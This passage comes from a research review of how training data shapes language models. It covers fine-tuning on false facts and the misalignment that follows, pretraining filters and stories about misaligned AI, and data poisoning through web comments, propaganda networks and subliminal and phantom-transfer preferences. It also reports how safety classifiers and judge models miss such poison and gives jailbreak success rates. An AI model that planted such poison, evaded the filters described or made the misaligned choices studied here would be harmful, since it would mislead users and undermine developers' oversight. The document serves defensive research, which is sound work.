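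After training, Qwen3.6-27B's free-form answers to new questions were about as wrong as the answers it had trained on. But in a multiple-choice test with the true answer and one wrong answer from each level, it still gave the true answer the highest probability. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this mismatch "internal inconsistency" and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

The researchers also measured persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Training on wrong answers moved the model towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and moved it further when the answers were more wrong. This result is consistent with the model saying things it doesn't believe, but also with it having picked up a dishonest character from its training data.

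### One false fact at a time

Developers rarely train a model on obviously false answers, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in the Gulf of Mexico, but they do update models with new facts. A true update can contradict what a model knows, just as a false one can. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which each model learned a single false fact, such as that Britain had voted to remain in the European Union. Of 20 candidate facts, they used the 12 for which the original model clearly represented the true version. The other eight concerned events after its training data ended, so the model had no belief to contradict.

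For each fact, they wrote 120 questions and collected two sets of false answers. For the first set, they told the model to answer incorrectly, based on the false claim, and never admit that the claim was false. For the second, they described a world in which the claim was true, including its consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim was true. They again removed the instructions before training. They also made matching sets of true answers as controls.

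A truthfulness probe measured how much of the original belief survived:

$$m = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{false}}$ are the probe's average scores for statements of the true and the false version, and $\sigma$ is the spread of its scores on unrelated text. A positive $m$ means the model still represents the true version as more true, while a negative $m$ means it now represents the false version as more true.

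Among models trained on the first set, misalignment rose with $m$, with a correlation of 0.96 on the usual questions and 0.77 on the institute's. The model trained on a false fact about Pluto was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted, and the 0.96 seems to exclude it. Leaving out such an outlier can make a correlation look much stronger, particularly with only 12 facts.

For 11 of the 12 facts, the coherent story did less harm than the instruction to assert the falsehood. For the other fact, about mitochondria, the two did equal harm on the institute's questions, but the story did less harm on the usual questions. The story's advantage was largest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost disappeared for some recent events, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. Most of the models trained on the story had a negative $m$, meaning they had adopted the falsehood.

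A model that stated the false referendum result while still representing the truth internally behaved worse in other respects than one that fully accepted the false result. If prior knowledge protects a model's beliefs but not its answers, it may therefore make the model's behaviour worse elsewhere.

### Is disbelief the cause?

Most of the evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the two experiments measure inconsistency differently. In the experiment with single facts, the worst-behaved models were those whose probe still separated truth from falsehood. In the experiment with levels of wrongness, the probe became worse at separating the trained kind of wrong answer from the truth as the answers became more wrong, while misalignment increased. Only the multiple-choice test showed that those models still preferred the truth. The probe results alone would seem to contradict each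 other.

The multiple-choice result may also depend on the format. The models had trained on full answers and never on choosing a letter, so their tendency to answer wrongly may just not have carried over to multiple choice. The conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found also depended on format.

Wrong answers could also do damage through the character they imply. An assistant that places the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico looks careless or dishonest, while one that places it in Madrid may have made a mistake. More absurd answers are harder for the model to believe and also imply worse character, so the correlation between wrongness and damage can't separate the two explanations. Disagreement is at least a plausible factor, since researchers have seen some models behave differently when they recognise training they disagree with.

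Comparing the two sets of answers for the same fact is a better test, because the false claim stays fixed while belief changes, though the wording of the answers changes too. At the same level of surviving belief, the answers written under the instruction to be incorrect still did more harm, so belief can't be the whole explanation. Those answers may carry traces of the instruction. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that, for all seven facts they compared, the answers written under this instruction scored higher on the persona vector for sycophancy. Such hidden traces can matter, as when number lists passed one model's preference for owls on to another.

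The kind of fact is also a complication, because a model has read far more about the largest ocean than about the Fosse prize. Its knowledge of the ocean is likely to survive training better, and contradicting that knowledge may disturb more of the network for reasons unrelated to any inconsistency.

A stronger test would keep the training answers the same and change the model's belief beforehand. Experimenters could first use synthetic documents to make one copy of the model believe that Britain had voted to remain, and give another copy the same amount of training on an unrelated false claim. They would then fine-tune both on identical answers about the referendum. If the first copy became less misaligned than the second, disbelief would be a likely cause of the misalignment. If both became equally misaligned, something in the answers would be a better explanation. The causal claim is plausible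 but unproven until someone runs such a test.

### What the screening tools missed

Common screening tools gave little warning of the harm. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran the answers for the same seven facts through Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, and through GPT-4o as a judge of harm. The classifier flagged at most 2.25% of any set of false answers, and the judge at most 1.25%. Both tools flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice, so they could detect explicit harm. Llama Guard also flagged almost half of a set of prudent financial advice, apparently because of its subject.

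Both sets of false answers scored higher than their true controls on the persona vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the two sets scored about the same, although one did more harm, and a developer would not normally have matching true answers for comparison. The difference in sycophancy was consistent, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues could not tell whether it reflected the later misalignment or only the instruction used to write the answers.

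A simple classifier that counted words told the two sets of answers apart with 89.3% accuracy. When the researchers trained it on six facts and tested it on the seventh, its accuracy fell to 59.6% (guessing would give 50%). It had mostly learned wording specific to each fact.

The misalignment was broad enough for ordinary tests to reveal it after training. For updates, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also suggest checking whether the model believes the new fact, not just whether it states it. That check could help a developer who knows the update is true, but a poisoned update would pass if the model had fully adopted the falsehood.

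## Changing the mix of pretraining data on purpose

A developer who distrusts some kind of text can change the corpus before training. If models discounted unwanted material by themselves, removing it would make little difference. Several groups have tested this by training otherwise similar models on different mixes of text. A change in the mix can affect a model's knowledge, its behaviour and its ability to recognise a kind of text, and these don't always change together.

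### Taking dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. In the strictest version, a keyword filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main corpus and 9% from the smaller one used at the end of pretraining. They repeated some of the remaining text to keep the number of tokens the same.

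They tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Many of the questions were easy to guess, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. So the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, in which models had to judge each answer without seeing the others. They showed no loss of general ability.

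The filtered models' ignorance also survived 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after normal pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one suppression method but taught the filtered models no dangerous biology.

Models trained on the filtered data could still understand the subject when they read about it, and they answered questions well when given a paper's abstract that contained the answer. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it this kind of text.

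The removed papers were presumably mostly accurate and gave a reader no reason to doubt them, so these results don't show that models fail to discount bad text. In a more relevant experiment, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with errors, subtle in one version and blatant in another, and added them near the end of pretraining. They hoped the false papers would protect the models better than filtering alone, but found no compelling evidence that they did. Training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores.

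O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. They also suspect that, because each paper was rewritten separately, the papers gave the models no coherent false account to learn. That would fit the results of Krestnikov and of Slocum and colleagues, whose models generally failed to discount coherent falsehoods.

### Training against the removed text

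A developer who has found the unwanted documents can also use them to push the model away from their contents. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested this on models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, with medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the most medical part of what they had removed. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, that step is

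$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_F(\theta)$$

Here $L_F$ is the loss on the medical documents, $\eta$ is the ordinary step size, and $c$ sets the strength. The plus sign, where ordinary training has a minus, makes the model worse at predicting medical text.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At the smallest size, the model trained with filtering alone needed 0.13 million tokens, and the one trained with filtering and suppression needed 0.39 million. At the largest size, they needed 0.10 million and 2.09 million, a difference of about 20 times. With a method that removed the knowledge after pretraining, a model of that size needed only 0.15 million tokens.

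At the largest model size, suppression raised the loss on questions in biology, a nearby subject, somewhat more than filtering alone did. The protection was also small in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the number used to pretrain the largest model. Every method eventually failed. The researchers pretrained each model only once.

Filtering looks much weaker here than in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, but the two experiments tested different abilities. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which depends partly on the papers' vocabulary and style. A model can probably learn those from far less text than it needs to answer questions about particular facts. The experiments also used models of different sizes and subjects of different breadth, so their token counts aren't comparable.

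### Stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

A developer might want to change more than a model's knowledge. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked in *Alignment Pretraining* whether a model's behaviour depends on what it reads about AI systems in its corpus. Web text includes science fiction about murderous computers and technical papers about deceptive models. A model that understood these texts could recognise them as fiction or speculation and behave no differently.

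They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each, then trained each on another 50 billion in a further stage. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news reports, lectures and film plots, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

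The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, the model is designing its successor and must choose between the goals its developers specified and its own. The researchers had generated synthetic documents from only some of these scenarios. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any assistant training.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
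|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The model trained on ordinary text did only slightly better than random choice, which would score 50%. Adding bad examples brought it to about chance on the scenarios those examples covered and made no difference on the others. Good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to scenarios without any documents. Many of the good documents describe an AI that considers the harmful action and explains why it rejects it, so a model may learn more from them than from the absence of bad examples.

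All four models then went through the same assistant training, on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one with ordinary text. The model with bad examples also ended up better than the one with ordinary text, although it had started out worse. Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. However, the good documents did not protect the model against emergent misalignment, and they lowered its scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

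Tice and colleagues ran each version only once, using about 20,000 hours of GPU time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists cost, errors and slow feedback among the obstacles to all such experiments.

A test closer to commercial practice was less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its earlier reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of these documents between pretraining and reinforcement learning. On the original scenarios, the results were in the same order, with smaller gaps. In realistic conversations, the good and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and both versions did at least as well as a model trained on neither. On agentic tasks, there was no significant difference on average. The differences faded even though the later training,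 which involved mathematics, coding and reasoning, included no safety training.

### Knowing the rules and not following them

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) separated knowledge from behaviour more sharply. Its models chose crews for trading ships, either by the rules of an invented charter or by price. The largest, GLM-4.5-Air, first trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice of crew. When the researchers made the two conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

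They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In a model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers, profitable choices fell from 92% to 46% when 2% of the examples favoured the charter.

The model that had stopped following the charter could still recite it and still claimed to prefer rules to profit. The documents had therefore changed the model's knowledge and statements much more durably than its behavior. Testing it only with questions about its principles would have missed this difference.

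In another test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Training on documents about the other two raised the model's adherence to them from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents only described those rules instead of showing them in use.

Pretraining text can affect how much damage later training does, although Baines and colleagues and OpenAI give reasons to doubt that it permanently sets a model's behaviour. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that had ended pretraining on ordinary web text with models that had ended it on text about safety. Training on pairs of better and worse answers then reduced refusals of unsafe requests by 51.2 percentage points in the web-text models and 35.7 in the safety-text models. A single pass through 219 million tokens of safety text was enough for the same benefit.

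### When toxic text made a model easier to correct

Removing a kind of text can also leave a model understanding it poorly. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with much abusive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the corpus.

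The models got better at telling toxic text from harmless text as the share of 4chan posts in the pretraining data rose. Their output also became more toxic, at least up to a share of 20%. Better recognition alone did not stop them from reproducing the kind of toxic text they were trained on.

It became useful when the researchers corrected the models afterwards. One method was steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it generates text. The table gives the toxicity of the models' continuations on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

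| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

With weak steering, the model trained partly on 4chan was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering. It also predicted ordinary text better, with a loss of 2.65 compared with 2.88. Strong steering harmed the 4chan model more than the clean model, so the benefit depends on steering no more than necessary. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the corpus, steering became less effective, though it still worked better than on the clean model.

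Li and colleagues explain the effect through the geometry of a model's activations. A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts must overlap. They measure the overlap for concept $i$ as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

where $v_i$ is a direction of length 1. Steering subtracts $\alpha$ times the toxicity direction from the activations. If another concept has an overlap of 0.8 with toxicity and $\alpha$ is 10, steering also shifts that concept by 8, which may damage unrelated abilities. In a very small model with 12 patterns in four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped more with the others, and the overlap fell as the pattern became more common.

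The evidence from the language models is less direct. The researchers trained probes to detect toxicity from different parts of each model. With 25% toxic data, the probes' average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, but more of them became highly accurate. This matters because steering acts on the parts of the model with the most accurate probes.

The benefit of toxic pretraining data depended on how later steps used the concept of toxicity. The data improved results by less than two points when the model was then trained on examples of good answers, and by about 11 points when it was trained on pairs contrasting a better answer with a worse one. Weak steering, which acts on the toxicity direction itself, gained about 20 points. A developer who skips such a step, or whose users can undo it, gets a more toxic model without the benefit. Without steering, an attack designed to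 make the models comply with harmful requests succeeded 82% of the time on the model trained with toxic data and 80% on the clean one. With strong steering, the rates were 38.5% and 46%.

### Which bad data to keep

O'Brien and colleagues got better results by removing bad data, and Li and colleagues by adding some. Both results can be true because O'Brien's group wanted a model that lacked certain facts, while Li's group wanted one that avoided a style of writing.

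O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar distinction, which they describe as speculative. Filtering should work well against unwanted knowledge, because a precise scientific fact appears in few documents and a model can't easily work it out from the rest of the corpus. It should work poorly against unwanted behaviour, because being rude or complying with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from ordinary text.

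*No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators trained on more unsafe pictures produced more unsafe output. Models trained only on pictures that a filter judged safe still produced some, apparently by combining harmless parts. Fine-tuning on only safe pictures then raised the rate of unsafe output in every model, which undid part of the benefit of filtering.

Filtering out harmful content can even make language models less safe. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports early results in which it consistently had this effect on models with 1.7 billion parameters. The results of Tice and colleagues fit the distinction between knowledge and behaviour less well, because removing discussion of AI did improve behaviour before assistant training. Perhaps choosing to deceive one's developers depends on specific ideas about what an AI might do, and so falls somewhere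 between knowledge and behaviour. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model may not have known the considerations that make the harmful option attractive.

A developer can also keep the information and change how the text presents it. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful web text to explain the risks, producing over 100 billion tokens. They required every sentence to be safe on its own, whereas the warnings that failed in the experiments by Penman and by Slocum and colleagues left the false sentences below them intact.

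A further risk of keeping bad examples is that a model that has learned more about bad behaviour may be easier to corrupt, even if it may also be easier to correct. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used small artificial tasks, each with a good and a bad version, and varied the share of the bad version in pretraining. The models then learned the good version, and after that the bad version of a single task. When that task was hard to learn, more bad data in pretraining made the bad behaviour spread further to other tasks. The ratio of its strength on those tasks to its strength on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. When the task was easy, the share of bad data made little difference.

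The distinction between knowledge and behaviour suggests that removing poisoned data is the better defence against planted claims and backdoors, since both usually come from a small set of documents and a model could not work them out from the rest. Including some false text might help a model form a clearer concept of falsehood, but Li and colleagues tested only toxicity. Steering a model away from falsehood would work only for claims it still represents as false, which rules out many implanted ones, whereas steering it away from toxicity changes how it writes about every subject.

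## Filtering by meaning, and what reaches real training sets

Developers can use a model that understands text to check each document, and delete whatever it flags. This can work only if the poison is in a form that a reader could object to, and filtering matters only if poison gets into the data that developers collect.

### From web page to training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that outsiders could tamper with ten popular datasets collected from the web. Many such datasets were not fixed files, for reasons of cost, privacy and law, so their content could change before a developer collected it. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind at the time. Their remedies included checking that a download matches the original and delaying new content until moderators have had time to undo malicious edits, neither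 of which requires the developer to understand the text.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at text that strangers leave in public comment sections. Their measure, HalfLife, estimates the chance that such text ends up in a training corpus:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page kept})$$

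They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. To estimate the other two terms without altering live websites, they replaced real comments in saved pages with planted ones and ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters. The product of the three terms is about 0.13%. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

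The estimate is probably too high. Only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and counting just those would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. Moderators would also remove some comments. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than those used for Dolma 3.

The comments' claims had little effect on the filters' decisions. The filters check features such as length, repetition, language and general quality, and keep or drop whole pages. Pages with their original comments survived 7.2% of the time, not significantly more often than pages with planted ones. One planted comment that passed every filter claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. A current model would almost certainly classify this claim as false if a developer asked it to check.

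Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text in better prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini. Random characters planted as answers survived in only 1.2% of documents, and a trigger string for harmful answers survived in 6.7%, but claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3%. A good rewrite preserves the meaning of a text, so it removes poison that has no meaning but keeps false claims.

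They also pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included planted comparisons, such as the claim that Boeing is better than Airbus. At a poison rate of 0.001%, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Assistant training shrank the difference from 11.2 points to 2.3. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift after assistant training, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues had found the opposite trend for a backdoor, which larger models retained better. One possible reason is that a general preference has no rare trigger to separate it from the later training.

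### Propaganda in chatbots' answers

The best-known case of suspected poisoning outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to target chatbots rather than human readers. Its staff called this "LLM grooming" and explain the term in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

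A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). In the audit, the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda*, they correctly identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of answers, and the remaining 18.2% were inconclusive.

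NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a failure rate of 24%. This figure counts both false answers and failures to respond, so it is more comparable to the March total for false and inconclusive answers (about 52%) than to the March figure for false answers alone (33%).

A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found that chatbots repeated disinformation much less often. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the researchers put 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked themes to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. The UTS article also reports what it calls an anecdotal test, in which ChatGPT and Copilot answered two of NewsGuard's own prompts and called both claims false. By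 then the companies had had months to react to the audit. The gap between 33% and 5% may come mostly from the choice of questions, because a question built around one invented story is more likely to produce that story than a question about the war in general.

None of these percentages shows that propaganda entered the training data. Many chatbots search the web before they answer and add the pages they find to the model's input, so they can repeat an article published that morning even if the model's weights haven't changed for months. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", but the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* presents the same audit as a case of contaminated training data. When a chatbot cites one of the network's pages, the page is more likely to have come from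 a search than from the training data. Lawfare points to "data voids", subjects that reliable outlets have covered so little that a search finds mainly the false story.

An auditor could separate the two routes by asking the same questions with search switched off. A model whose training ended before the false story appeared would be a useful control, since it could get the story only through search. The choice of defence depends on the route, because cleaning the training corpus would not stop a chatbot from finding the same pages in a search.

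### Poison that a reader could catch

Medicine is a favourable case for checking claims by meaning because much accepted medical knowledge is already recorded. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests stayed the same. The researchers then checked the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of accepted links between, for example, drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, but its F1 score of 85.7% implies that about one in five flagged answers was sound.

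This check works on the model's output, so nobody has to find the poisoned documents, but the poisoning's effect on the weights remains. It works only for claims that the graph covers, and no comparable database exists for a village council or an invented dwarf planet.

Poison is easiest for a reader to catch when a single example is visibly wrong, as with a false statement about a well-known drug, an openly harmful answer or a burst of gibberish. Other poison shows up only across many examples, as when every article in a set leans the same way. Even an easily recognised false answer can get through a filter that checks for something else. In experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, Llama Guard and GPT-4o flagged almost none of the answers containing false facts, because both were checking for harm rather than factual errors.

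### Numbers that carry a preference

Some poisoned data contains no claims. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through data with no visible connection to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard every continuation that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest without mentioning cats. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" far more often than before when they ask for its favourite animal.

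A list such as "412, 533, 654" is neither true nor false, so a filter based on meaning has no basis for removing it. Nief and colleagues cite work showing that the trait passes from teacher to student through the positions where the two would predict different digits. When the experimenters left those positions out of the loss, the effect disappeared. This fits the training objective, since the weight updates would cancel out on average if the teacher's digits followed the student's own probabilities exactly. Any net update therefore comes from the differences between the two models. A reader would need to know the student's probabilities for every digit to see the signal.

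The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained the student through an adapter of the common type called LoRA, which adds a small correction to a fixed matrix of weights $W_0$:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The matrix $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The number $r$, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. If $W_0$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 has 64,000. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8, and those for eagles, owls and wolves were strongest at rank 64. The effect was weaker at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They suggest that at some ranks the adapter can match the teacher's digits only by also learning the preference.

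The effect also weakened when the system prompt changed. Qwen students trained at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, 19.9% with ChatGPT's system prompt, and 12.9% with none. Cloud and colleagues found that almost nothing passed from GPT-4o to Qwen, so an attacker would need to know which model the developer planned to train. Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether the result in OpenAI's own models is also an artifact of adapters, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

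### A preference spread over ordinary answers

Two studies by overlapping teams tested whether filters could catch a similar kind of poison in more realistic data. In the first, *Insider Training* (2025), Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues imagined an insider who wants to make a model fond of turkeys or of the United Kingdom. The 10,000 training examples appeared only to teach the model to be concise. But the answers came from a model that had been told to love the target, and the researchers had removed every open reference to that target.

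They compared three kinds of screening with deleting 10% of the examples at random. One looked for unusually frequent words, another looked for clusters of examples with similar meanings, and in the third, GPT-5-mini listed suspicious themes and then removed the examples that matched them. On the concise answers, the three methods caught between 2% and 16% of the poisoned examples, so they did about as well as random deletion.

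The methods did better against poisoned reinforcement learning, where some prompts invited the model to talk about the target and a corrupt grader rewarded praise of it. Clustering caught 68% of the prompts about turkeys, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 6% of the hand-written prompts about the UK. In the ordinary data the researchers started from, 2.2% of examples mention the UK and 0.1% mention turkeys, which may be why the turkey prompts stood out.

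Methods that look for unusual data also flag legitimate data made for a special purpose. When the researchers set the word-frequency method to flag 10% of clean examples, it flagged 77.6% of a legitimate dataset for teaching models to refuse harmful requests. Unusual data are not necessarily planted, as Khaddaj and colleagues had argued about images.

The second study, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), used a larger dataset of 52,000 everyday requests and had the teacher admire Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the UK. When asked to explain what an API is, the pro-British teacher wrote "A software intermediary." Before training a student, the researchers removed every answer that matched a list of about 100 patterns or in which GPT-5.1-mini detected any sign of the preference. They then tested further screening on the remaining answers, and the same kinds of screening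 on more conventional poison. The table gives the percentage of poisoned examples that each method removed. For every set except the backdoor, the researchers gave the judge model a description of how the attack worked and its target.

| Poisoned data | Unusual words | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with the trigger word "BadMagick" | 100 | 100 |
| Answers matching Hitler's biography | 100 | 100 |
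| Answers about Israeli dishes | 0 | 100 |
| Concise answers, pro-UK teacher | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Concise answers, pro-Stalin teacher | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Concise answers, pro-Reagan teacher | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Concise answers, pro-Catholic teacher | 4.4 | 1.4 |

The judge model caught every example of the conventional poison, including the set about Israeli dishes, of which filtering by word counts caught none. It removed about the same share of the concise answers as it wrongly removed from clean data.

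The next table shows the percentage of the time that GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite after training on each set. Models trained on clean data hardly ever named it. For the last column, GPT-5.1-mini reworded every answer before training.

| Teacher's preference | 10% removed at random | Informed judge | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 |
| Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 |
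| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 |

Rewording worked better than *Phantom Transfer* suggests by calling the reductions marginal. It cut the preference for Stalin by three quarters in GPT-4.1, and the preference for Reagan from 78% to 24% in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. But neither rewording nor any other method removed the poison reliably. The paper counts 11 defences, including the random deletion.

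Unlike most subliminal learning, this poison passed between unrelated models, including from Google's Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1. This suggests that it relies on associations that different models share, such as between certain turns of phrase and being British. Some were visible in the pro-British data. For example, the judge had removed "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords.", a list of things people forget for a party, and the rewording changed "bin liners" to "trash bags". Removing such examples was not enough to stop the poison, and the researchers say that nobody has yet identified the features that carry the preference.

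One possible explanation is that almost every answer carries a little of it. Suppose an answer is on average 1% more likely to come from a pro-British teacher than from a neutral one. A filter that judges one answer at a time sees odds that have changed by a factor of 1.01, which is practically nothing. Over 1,000 independent answers, the factor is

$$1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$$

Training adds up the small effects of all the answers, while the filter judges each answer separately. In a further test consistent with this explanation, the researchers trained a classifier on actual poisoned examples to tell the four kinds of poison and clean data apart. It was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That is too inaccurate for deciding which examples to delete, but over several thousand examples it should be enough to show that a dataset is poisoned. However, the defender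 would need samples of the same poison to train the classifier.

The attack also needs a larger share of poisoned data than a backdoor does. Its strength depended on the poison rate, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 among 6,000. The main tests used only poisoned examples. Clean answers apparently dilute a general preference but not a response to a rare trigger. An attacker would therefore need to control a large part of a fine-tuning set, which is plausible for an insider or the supplier of a complete dataset but much less so for someone who posts comments on websites.

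When the researchers trained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on the same data about 30 public figures, the larger models learned the preference for more of the figures, so greater capability gave no protection. Questioning the trained models was a better way to detect the poisoning than reading the data. A judge found something odd in every direct interrogation of a model with a pro-Reagan preference that needed no trigger, compared with 30% for a clean model. Questioning did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

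### Tracing harm through gradients

If the content of an example doesn't reveal its effect, a developer can try to measure the effect directly by comparing gradients, as in the experiment with source tags. If an example's gradient is similar to that of a harmful answer, a small training step on the example makes that answer more probable. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) makes this practical for large datasets by compressing the gradients and computing them only for the last four blocks of layers. The method processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight GPUs.

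They first tested the method on emergent misalignment, using 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 similar examples of secure code. They took models already misaligned by the insecure code, collected harmful answers that these models gave to questions unrelated to programming, and compared gradients. In a Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was only 60.4%, where chance is 50%. These comparisons needed an already misaligned model and examples of its harmful answers, so they are closer to investigating after the fact than to filtering.

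Reddy and colleagues also filtered Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by removing the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest to those of a public collection of unsafe answers. The table gives the success rate, in percent, of an attack that adds a specially chosen string to harmful requests.

| Model | All data | Judge model removed 20% | Gradient method removed 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
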